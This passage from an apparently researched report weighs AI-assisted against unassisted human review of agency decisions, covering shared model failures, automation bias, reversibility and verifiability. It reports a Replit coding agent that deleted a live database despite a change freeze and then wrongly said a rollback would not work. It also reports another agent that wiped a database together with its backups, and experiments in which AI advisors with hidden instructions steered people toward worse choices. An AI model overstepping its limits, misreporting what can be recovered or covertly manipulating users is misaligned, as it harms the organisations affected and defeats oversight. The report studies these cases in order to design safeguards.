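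At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs written by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. Many made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

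A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and a vote easily removes those because hardly any other program failed on the same inputs. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because their members shared a fault. The experiment covers only one specification, and a different one might lead to fewer shared faults.

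*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. In about 66% of the pairs, the programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The share rose to 72% for edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. An agency that picks an assisting AI from another developer should therefore gain some independence, but much less than the difference in developer might suggest.

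The studies seem to conflict on one point. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, while Goel and colleagues found that stronger models were more alike. This may be partly because they compared different kinds of pairs. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy. Nogueira and colleagues also compared strong models with weak ones, and their measure gives such pairs lower similarity scores. For example, a program that fails one test and a program that fails five can't score as high as two programs that fail the same five. The tasks also differed, and which pattern fits the work of a benefits office remains an open question.

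Most of these results concern models doing the same job in parallel. Only the grading experiment had one model check another's work. Nobody has yet measured the coincident-failure ratio for the pairs of models that agencies use.

### Do people go along with the AI?

People usually assume that professionals who work with an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The company tested this assumption in a randomized trial, which *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reports in full. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, each analyzed data from a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then recommended whether to expand an advisory program for farmers or end it.

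Before making their recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices on which experts can reasonably differ. According to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), these included whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and whether to weight every farm equally or count large producers more. For each choice, and for the recommendation itself, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, which the analysts did not know. A hidden prompt instructed the agent to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

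On the four analytical choices, the analysts picked the option that the agent favored 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have picked that option about half the time, because a coin flip decided which one the agent favored. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more popular when the agent argued for it than when the agent argued for the alternative.

The agent's opinion had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which could be chance with so few participants (p = 0.069). But the agent may also have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An agency that leaves the analysis to an AI and the decision to an official may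 be giving the AI more influence over the decision than it intends.

When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asking reviewers whether an AI influenced them is therefore a poor way to check their independence.

The trial's implications for errors are less clear. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent had not made a mistake, and may have had no strong view to give up. People might resist an answer they could show to be false. The analysts were also producing an analysis with the agent's help, and a reviewer who receives someone else's finished decision may be more suspicious. The researchers registered their statistical plan only after 17 participants had started.

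The AI also had large benefits. Serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, an employer who removed the AI to get more independent judgments would have received worse analyses more slowly.

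Physicians sometimes follow advice that is plainly wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each had 20 hours of training in using AI. All of them could consult a language model's recommendations, but the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases for half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

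The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but it had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't directly compare assisted with unassisted review. An earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Ghanem cites, included such a group. Participants with a coding assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

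In response to the physician research, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that any wrong information would have this effect, whether or not it came from an AI. An experiment described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, supports their point. Researchers showed real estate agents altered asking prices, which swayed their valuations as much as those of undergraduates, even though the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it.

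If Zwaan and colleagues are right, training people to distrust AI in particular may not help much, and a reviewer who is supposed to be independent shouldn't see a colleague's conclusion either. But this weakens the case for unassisted review only slightly, since seeing a wrong answer does harm whatever its source. An AI may also spread the harm more widely than colleagues, who make different mistakes, because one model can show the same wrong answer to every reviewer in an agency.

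Expertise does not reliably protect reviewers from an AI's errors. In a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, also described by The Transmitter, the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer's markings. That is a small group, and the software was an older kind than today's language models. In Anthropic's trial, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence.

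Ma and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results for experts in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, in which twenty professionals did the same data science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and so completed less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have both delegated more and made more mistakes. Even so, the result fits the view that experts avoid an AI's errors mainly when they take the time to check, which uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

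### People share errors too

A skeptic might doubt that a person is any more independent than a second AI. Officials take the same courses and read the same manuals, and the programmers in the 1986 experiment made the same mistakes without speaking to one another.

Ghanem replies that the relevant covariance is between the reviewer and the AI under review. Two officials from the same office may forget the same rule, but either could still be a good check on an AI that tends to overlook something else. Their similarity does reduce the value of adding a second unassisted official to the first.

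People and language models learn in different ways from different material, so Ghanem expects a person to share fewer errors with a model than another model would. The evidence for this is indirect. Image classifiers can fail almost completely on pictures subtly altered to deceive them, whereas the same alterations affect people much less, and only when they have very little time to look. This finding may not carry over to asylum interviews and compensation claims, because those tasks are very different from classifying pictures and because language models learn from text that people wrote, including its mistakes.

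There are also signs that people and AIs find some of the same problems hard. The shared failures of the 1986 programmers were mostly in particular geometric calculations, and the main shared failures of the 2026 coding agents were also in geometry. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, the sentences on which the AI was least confident were also harder for people, although people did better on them than the AI did. A typical unassisted reviewer probably has a ratio above 1 against a typical AI but below that of a closely related model, though how far below can only be found by measuring it.

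A person can be more independent of the AI than a checking model is and still catch fewer of its errors. Suppose the person misses 40% of planted errors and has a ratio of 1.6, so they would miss 64% of the AI's own errors. A model that misses 25% of planted errors and has a ratio of 2.2 would miss 55%. The model catches more, despite being less independent, because it is much better at finding errors in general. The person would catch more only if the model's ratio exceeded 2.56.

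But the agency can use both. If the model and the person check the decision separately, and a senior official reviews every case that either flags, an error gets through this stage only if both miss it. At best, if they miss errors independently, about 35% of the AI's errors would get through. The true figure would be higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch, but it can't exceed 55%, the share that the model misses by itself. Showing the person the model's answer beforehand could reduce this gain. The drawback of separate checks is that the senior official also has to review every sound decision that either one flags.

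### Does it help to decide first?

Human-first review, in which the official records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, seems to let the official use the AI's knowledge without being swayed by it. It saves the official no time, so it is worthwhile only if it improves final decisions.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion: having them decide before seeing it, ask for it, or wait for it. Taken together, the three designs made the 199 participants less likely to accept wrong suggestions than ordinary explanations did, though they still accepted many. People liked the most effective designs least, which could make them hard to sustain in an office. The AI was simulated and the task was to swap ingredients in meals, so the result gives only modest support for rules about asylum or disability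 claims.

Later studies with physicians have not found a clear advantage to giving an opinion before seeing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after they gave their own. Both groups then received an AI-written summary of where the two opinions agreed and differed. Accuracy averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional reference sources, and the AI alone scored 90%.

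The AI was so accurate that the clinicians had more to gain from following it than from resisting it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about cases where the AI is wrong, which are the reason for having unassisted review. Forming a view first did not help either in a study of 48 physicians who judged heart sounds, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026.

People are easily swayed from opinions they have already formed. In Anthropic's trial, some analysts had taken a side on one of the four choices before the agent argued for its own. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. The research team nevertheless suggests that agents could ask for the user's position first, or present the best arguments for both sides. Asking first would at least leave a record of what the analyst thought, even if the analyst then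 switched.

A manipulative AI can also change opinions that people have already recorded. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues on everyday financial and emotional decisions. The 233 participants rated their options, consulted an AI advisor and then rated the options again. Some advisors had hidden instructions to promote an option the researchers had designed to be worse. These advisors shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones, and most participants still called them helpful. Recording a rating first was therefore not enough to prevent the effect, though the experiment cannot show whether it reduced it, because every participant did so.

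None of these studies measures how the order affects the coincident-failure ratio. Ghanem predicts that the ratio will be higher for reviewers who see the AI's verdict first than for those who see it afterwards, but presents this as an untested hypothesis.

The results make more sense if we separate the official's first judgment from the final one. The first should be as independent as an unassisted review, but the final one may not be. Suppose an official working alone catches 36 of 100 errors, all of which the AI missed. If the official then defers to the AI on half of them, the final judgments catch only 18, and an agency that acts only on those judgments loses half the benefit of the unassisted review it paid for.

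The agency could instead keep the first official's initial judgment and send the case to a second official whenever that judgment conflicts with the AI's answer. All 36 errors would then get a second review, even if the first official had since changed their mind. The second official should see the evidence without being told who reached which conclusion, because the AI's answer may sway them too. Sound decisions that the first official wrongly objected to will also be sent for review, so the agency has to plan for that extra work.

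Keeping both judgments also lets the agency measure how the AI affects its reviewers. In cases where the right answer later becomes known, it can count how often officials changed from wrong to right after seeing the AI's answer, and how often from right to wrong. If the AI's answers correct 30 mistakes and introduce 10, officials make fewer mistakes overall when they see them. Counting separately for each type of case might reveal some types, such as claims with unusual medical histories, where the AI introduces more mistakes than it corrects. The reasons for unassisted review are strongest in those cases.

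All this assumes that officials put effort into their first judgment. Officials who know they can see the AI's answer next may guess quickly and wait for it to correct them. The agency can test for this by planting the same errors in human-first and unassisted reviews. If officials catch fewer of the errors in their first judgments than in unassisted reviews, they were already relying on the AI before seeing its answer.

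## How much should irreversibility count?

Even when unassisted reviewers catch errors that assisted ones miss, unassisted review is worth the extra effort only if those errors do enough harm. The harm depends partly on whether anyone can undo the error. If the VA rates a veteran's disability too low, it can raise the rating later and pay the missed benefits. If the Home Office wrongly refuses an asylum claim and removes the claimant from the country, a correction may come too late.

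### What it takes to undo an action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts an AI agent's action as reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting can already restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Having an undo command is therefore not enough. A log of an agent's emails might meet the first requirement, but it can't retrieve a claimant's medical file that the agent sent to the wrong address.

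Whether an action passes this test depends on its environment. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box but Safari did not, and none of them restored text in a rich-text editor.

Recovery also gets harder once other people build on the change. In another test, an agent edited a file and someone then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later one. Merging the versions kept the later edit, but when both changes were on the same line, the merging procedure left the file unchanged. In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that row, but a simple comparison would have shown a perfect recovery because the database exactly matched its original state.

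### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy for the agent.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the recorded state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost, that gives an acceptable result | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete later | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
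| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending private information to an outsider | Never act without authorization |

Preparation can change an action's reversibility class, although saving a copy beforehand cannot undo a disclosure. Overwriting a database entry is R4 by default because the change is permanent as soon as the command finishes. When the researchers saved the old value first, they could restore it as long as nobody had changed the entry since.

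In the R2 class, someone has to find the result acceptable, and for Waghmare and Sufi that is the party that acts. This works for a deleted table that leaves an empty internal table behind, but less well for a public agency. The VA might think back pay makes up for a year of low payments, while a veteran who lost a home that year would disagree. An agency that uses these classes should judge recovery by what the affected person gets back.

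The classes are also hard to apply consistently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi saw ratings suggested by an AI and approved them for 139 of the tools, mostly in batches, and at least one suggestion was mistaken. Sufi also helped write the paper, so the review neither shows that half the labels are wrong nor independently confirms those that matched.

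The review kept 58 of the 68 draft labels at the two ends of the scale, R0 and R4, but only 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools the draft placed in R1, it left only one there. Many of the differences concerned whether an outsider might have noticed the change and who could carry out the recovery. By default, the software asks for a person's approval before any action rated R2 or above, so the revised ratings would require approval for 36 of the 65 tools that could run without it under the draft. An agency would need to settle those two questions before using such labels to decide what people review.

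### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have worked out a more exact reason to be careful with irreversible choices, such as destroying a forest. Anyone who makes such a choice now gives up the chance to use what they learn later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) both make this argument. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment in a 1994 book, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) proved the two approaches formally equivalent.

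A hypothetical agency pays $40,000 a year to store recordings of old interviews. In a year, a court will rule on whether the agency needs them to defend its past decisions. There is a one in four chance that the court will rule that it does, in which case having the recordings in the second year is worth $240,000. The table covers two years and ignores interest.

| Choice | Value if the agency needs the recordings | Value if it does not | Expected value |
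|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them now | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Keep them for both years | $240,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Wait for the ruling, then decide | $240,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |

An analyst who compared only the first two rows would delete the recordings. Waiting is better, because the agency can keep them if it needs them and save the second year's storage if it doesn't. In Fisher's model, the option value is

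option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

where K is the value of keeping the recordings in the second year, D is the value of deleting them then, and E is the average over the possible rulings. The first term is what the agency can expect if it decides after the ruling, and the second is what it can expect if it must decide without one. Here the option value is $90,000 − $60,000, or $30,000. It can never be negative, since the agency can always ignore the ruling.

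But deleting the recordings now is worth $80,000, so the agency gains only $10,000 by waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses this narrower measure. If the ruling were not due for another five years, the agency would learn nothing by waiting one year and should delete the recordings now.

Henry showed that replacing uncertain values with their averages leads even people who don't mind risk to make too many irreversible decisions. Li (2026) goes further in *Metis AI*, arguing that maximizing expected value is the wrong approach when errors are unbounded and unrecoverable. The example doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it uses expected values throughout. The analyst erred by leaving waiting off the list of choices. Option value also varies in size. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified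 more conservation but mattered considerably less than valuing ordinary costs and benefits correctly.

For oversight, option value is mainly a reason to delay. When a decision depends on a ruling that a court has not yet made, no reviewer can find that ruling in the agency's files. Review helps when the missing information is already available, such as an account of torture that the AI left out of an asylum summary, but the official has to find it before the decision takes effect.

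### Backups, delays and staged rollouts

Sometimes an agency can act now and still be able to reverse the decision later. Suppose it can make a compressed copy of the recordings and restore them for $20,000 if the court requires it. Deleting the originals now then has an expected value of $125,000, before subtracting the cost of the copy. That is $35,000 more than waiting, so the copy is worth up to $35,000 to the agency.

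The same reasoning applies to routine decisions. Let H be the harm from a wrong decision that stands, d the chance that someone notices a missed error and repairs it in time, and r the cost of the repair, including any harm done in the meantime. The average loss from a missed error is then

L = d × r + (1 − d) × H

If H is $100,000 and nobody can repair anything, L is also $100,000. If the agency can repair 90% of missed errors for $2,000 each, L falls to $11,800. In the earlier invented example, where assisted reviewers catch 40% of errors and unassisted reviewers catch 60%, being able to make those repairs would save about $1,058 a decision, before the cost of providing that ability. Switching to unassisted review instead would gain about $171. Better repair helps with every error that assisted reviewers miss, while unassisted reviewers would catch only a third of those errors. With repair,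 L is also far below the example's break-even of $57,350, so the switch no longer pays.

A staged rollout limits H instead. Ghanem gives the example of installing a software fix on a small group of machines first, with an automatic return to the old version if something goes wrong. A benefits agency could send 100 automated letters and check the replies before sending thousands. The first recipients still bear the risk, but the agency can stop if their cases reveal a problem.

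An accident in July 2025 shows how much recovery can matter. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on changes and instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and wrote that "the rollback did work" (post reproduced in LatestLY, 2025).

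According to Ghanem, the data was restored from a snapshot that the platform had kept, and the outcome depended on the deletion being reversible, not on what the agent had been told. Replit's response fits that view. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Lemkin could have restored the data all along but at first relied on the agent's account of what was possible. An organization should test its recovery procedures to learn what it can restore, rather than rely on the AI that made the mistake.

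A backup also has to survive the error it is meant to repair. In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) explains that a single command destroyed both the live data and the backups because they were on the same storage volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data, but the deletion is R3 at best because PocketOS could not have recovered it alone.

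Railway then extended its 48-hour delay on website deletions to deletion commands sent by software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Those commands had previously taken effect immediately. The delay lets customers cancel mistaken deletions if they notice in time, without anyone having to review each one.

Both companies lacked a barrier that the agent could not get past. Neither accident supports unassisted review in particular, because almost any official would refuse to let an agent delete a live database during a freeze, even after reading an AI's summary of the request.

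### Trivial losses and losses that add up

In a sense, every choice is irreversible. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that a person who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also irreversible, but it doesn't call for special precautions. Sunstein suggests that, on one common reading, irreversibility "operates as a kind of amplifier" of harm. He compares this to American courts' rule for preliminary injunctions, which requires the harm to be serious as well as irreparable.

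An agency that reviewed every irreversible action would therefore waste much of its effort. Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels put 203 of the 536 tools above R0, and 115 of those (57%) are in R4. The labels don't show how often agents use each tool. But a message to an outsider is R4 even if it only confirms an appointment, and few agencies could have people review every such message unassisted.

Individually harmless actions can also combine into a serious loss. Each year's greenhouse gas emissions add to a stock that stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so even falling emissions can make the problem worse. An AI agent's actions can combine this way within minutes. Reading a confidential file and visiting a web page each change nothing, but a web request can carry the file's contents to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore assigns R4 to any action that could send data out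 once the agent has read data in the same session, unless someone has approved the destination.

The researchers applied this rule to recordings of earlier agent runs. In 29 of them, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their rule would have required a person's approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have produced nine more approval requests than the simpler rule's 1,895. All 11 extra catches came from treating web visits as possible leaks, so they support that assumption but provide little evidence about other kinds of attacks.

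Errors are harder to reverse when they are repeated many times. The VA can easily correct one faulty letter to a survivor, but correcting 8,000 takes a lot of staff time, and some of the recipients may have moved or died. Judging each letter separately would make the errors look more reversible than they are. One unassisted review of the rules behind the letters, before the software goes live, could do more good than reviews of a few hundred letters afterwards.

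### When waiting is also irreversible

The case for caution is less clear when caution also causes permanent losses. Sunstein writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A government that delays cutting emissions can't easily remove the gases later, but one that acts now can't recover money it spends on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary.

Keeping the recordings also risks irreversible harm, because someone might steal and publish them while the agency waits for the ruling. If the expected harm from a leak in the first year is more than $10,000, the agency should delete the recordings now after all. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that delay can mean missing an important opportunity, and that it helps only if the decision-maker expects to be better informed later or expects the action to become more beneficial.

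Unassisted review can itself cause irreversible losses. A wrong refusal of asylum may be final, but if slower reviews make every claimant wait longer, people with sound claims lose months they cannot get back.

When one kind of error is harder to repair than the other, an office can reserve unassisted review for the decisions that risk it. Wrongly granting a default judgment is harder to put right than wrongly rejecting one, so a court could give a second, unassisted review only to the requests it is about to grant. Asylum officials might review only refusals this way, so that approved claimants don't have to wait.

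### Decisions faster than any reviewer

Some decisions can't wait for a person. When an attacker is copying files from a company's network, security software may have seconds to cut off the affected machine. Ghanem argues that asking for approval of every such action would be theater, and that people should decide in advance by setting an "action envelope", a list of actions that the software may take immediately, with limits on each. For example, the software might be allowed to block a suspicious source of traffic if the block expires automatically and the number of blocks stays below a maximum. Every action on the list must be reversible within a time that the organization can tolerate, and people check the results afterwards. The software can't do anything else without approval, even when there is no time to wait for it.

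That last rule can cause harm. Disconnecting a hospital's server might interrupt care, but leaving it connected might let an attacker publish patient records. Ghanem would let software disconnect a live machine only if the organization has tested how to restore it automatically. Without such a test, the software has to leave the machine connected, and the leak may become permanent while it waits. Whoever sets the limits has to compare the harm from acting with the harm from doing nothing.

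Unassisted review is more practical for the limits than for the actions. An organization sets limits rarely and without much time pressure, and a mistake in them can affect thousands of later actions. Ghanem reserves changes to the limits for people, but a person who signs off on changes proposed by an AI has done only an assisted review. A team could instead write its own limits first, from records of past incidents, and then compare them with the AI's.

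### A multiplier on the other criteria

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion for how much a machine may do alone, because it "converts an error into a cost". In choosing between assisted and unassisted review, reversibility matters less than which reviewers catch more errors. Irreversibility raises L, which only multiplies the gap between the two catch rates. If unassisted reviewers catch fewer errors, even an irreversible decision should therefore stay with the assisted reviewers.

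A reversible decision can also warrant unassisted review. The VA can pay a survivor the benefits it wrongly withheld, but only if someone discovers the mistake. When nobody does, d is zero and the full loss stands, just as if the decision were irreversible. This is most likely when the assisting AI makes the same mistake as the system that wrote the letter and the survivor doesn't know enough to complain. A reversible decision with errors of that kind may deserve unassisted review more than an irreversible one whose errors the assisting AI reliably catches.

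## Does low verifiability call for unassisted judgment or undermine it?

A survivor may not notice that a letter leaves out a finding, but an inspector can catch the omission by comparing the letter with the file. Other errors stay hidden because nobody has a good way to look for them. When verifiability is this low, an unassisted opinion may be the only protection against the AI's errors, but it is hard to tell whether that opinion is any good.

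### Four reasons a decision is hard to check

Sometimes no method can establish whether a claim is true. For example, an asylum claimant may say that a police officer threatened them in private years ago, with no witnesses or documents to confirm it.

Sometimes a method of verification exists but takes too much work to use. This can change quickly, as it has in mathematics. In a formal proof, software checks every logical step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 11 days.

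In other cases, the outcome is known too late to inform the decision. A judge who releases a defendant before trial learns only months later whether the defendant returns to court.

Finally, the question may be about values. An asylum ministry has to decide how much doubt to resolve in a claimant's favor. Facts bear on that choice, but no later discovery will show that the ministry chose wrongly.

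One asylum claim can involve all four problems, so an agency should sort the questions within a decision rather than the decision as a whole. It should also ask whether the file could contain the answer to each question. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two possible cases leave identical records but call for different verdicts, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help. For example, a reference to a real paper and a reference to an invented one can look equally complete, and only a search of the literature can tell them apart. An official who reads a file without AI faces the same limit, so the agency would do better to pay for a search for the missing evidence.

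### What is an opinion worth when nobody knows the answer?

The argument for unassisted review is that nothing else would expose the AI's error. If a question has one right answer and the official and the AI disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose they disagree on 30% of claims. Their error rates must then add up to at least 30%, so the agency knows that one of them is wrong on at least 15% of claims, even if it doesn't know the right answers. In assisted review, an official who copies the AI removes the disagreement without making anyone more accurate.

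The argument against unassisted judgment is that a reviewer's disagreement with the AI doesn't show which of them is right. In their fact-checking experiments, Jain and colleagues could tell from an answer key that unassisted raters were less accurate than the AI. An agency without a key would have seen only that the raters and the AI disagreed.

In the break-even formula, this means that nobody knows the catch rate or the false reversal rate. In a bad case, the reviewer's objections have nothing to do with the truth, and the reviewer overturns the same share r of wrong and sound decisions. Compared with no review, and before counting staff time, the value of such a review is

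value = r × [eL − (1 − e)l]

where, as before, e is the share of wrong decisions, L the harm of missing one and l the harm of a false reversal. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the review does more harm than good unless L is more than 49 times l. And if L is that large, the agency would do better still by overturning every decision, which takes no reviewer at all. The agency therefore needs some reason to think that the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from sound ones.

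How much each argument matters depends on why the decision is hard to check.

| Why the decision is hard to check | What an unassisted reviewer can offer | Can the agency learn the catch rate? |
|---|---|---|
| No method exists | A second opinion that may reveal a disagreement | No |
| The method is too expensive | A cheaper substitute for the full check | Yes, by paying for the full check on a sample |
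| The outcome comes late | A judgment while the decision can still change | Partly, and only after a delay |
| The question is one of values | A choice by someone entitled to make it | No, because there is no error to catch |

Both arguments apply fully where no verification method exists. One way to account for both is to let the reviewer raise an objection but not overturn the decision. An objection might lead to a second interview. A mistaken objection would then cause an unnecessary interview rather than overturn a sound decision, which makes l much smaller.

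When a check is possible but expensive, the agency can run it on a random sample of cases, compare assisted with unassisted reviewers, and keep whichever does better. Not knowing which does better is then mostly a reason to pay for the sample. When outcomes are delayed, the agency can make the same comparison, but it may have replaced both the AI and the reviewers by the time the results arrive.

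Neither argument fits questions of values well. The official is there to make a choice rather than detect errors, so not knowing how often officials catch errors is no objection. The value of the review depends on whether the official has the authority to choose and really makes the choice.

### What a proof checker leaves for people to do

In mathematics, where a reliable check exists, errors can be found quickly. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two.

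None of the three came with code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, though about 45% of the 722 papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to check it for sign errors. But Lean itself can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem.

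But Lean cannot check whether the statement it has verified is the one the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but lets the numbers be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. People would discover the mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because a valid proof may exist and Lean will accept it.

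Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and some of the code covers intermediate results. But a reader who assumed "checked in Lean" meant that Lean had checked the main theorem would be wrong about one time in eight.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI systems go wrong when they translate mathematics into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two AI judges agreed that the meaning was right for only 57.7%. Human reviewers read all 67 translations that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected, and confirmed errors in 54.

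Newer models do much better. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same statements, a further review found translation errors in only 4 of their 54 rejected translations. But AI models did that review, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, was partly judging its own work.

People make these mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 statements that a team of mathematicians wrote by hand over ten months and then reviewed in depth. AI models later audited the statements and found mistakes in 11. This is a serious problem for treating unassisted expert review as the final word, since these experts were working carefully in their own field.

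*AI4SLT* (2026) reports the opposite experience from a project on statistical learning theory. Three false statements survived several rounds of an AI checking its own work, until a person constructed counterexamples. Browning and colleagues instead used models from two companies to check people's work. Together, the two cases favor having a person and an AI check separately over relying on either alone.

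Browning and colleagues in effect used human-first review. The mathematicians settled on a statement, the AI looked for faults in it, and the mathematicians judged each fault it reported. This order probably works well in mathematics because a counterexample is easy to confirm once found. An AI's objection to an asylum decision may not contain anything as easy to check.

Even reading the statement can become too much work. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof worked.

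### Who decides what the requirement should be?

A check against a stated requirement cannot show whether the requirement is right. Suppose the VA wrote software to check that every letter to a survivor included each finding on a list. If the list omitted a finding that the law requires, every letter could pass and still be wrong. A second program using the same list would pass them too, even if its code were written independently.

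Ghanem calls the power to settle such questions specification authority, and argues that it has to stay with the people or organization the system is for. This holds whether the checker is a language model, conventional software or a mathematical proof, because each compares work with a requirement that someone has already written.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in software that coordinates work across several computers and has mathematical proofs of correctness. By far the largest group came from wrong assumptions about the unproved components around the software, and two were in the specifications, according to *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems*, a summary of the research. The researchers spent more than eight months looking but found no bugs in the proved protocols, as Faria (2017) notes in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally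 Verified Distributed Systems*. The proofs worked where they applied, so reviewers would have gained most by examining the assumptions and specifications the proofs relied on.

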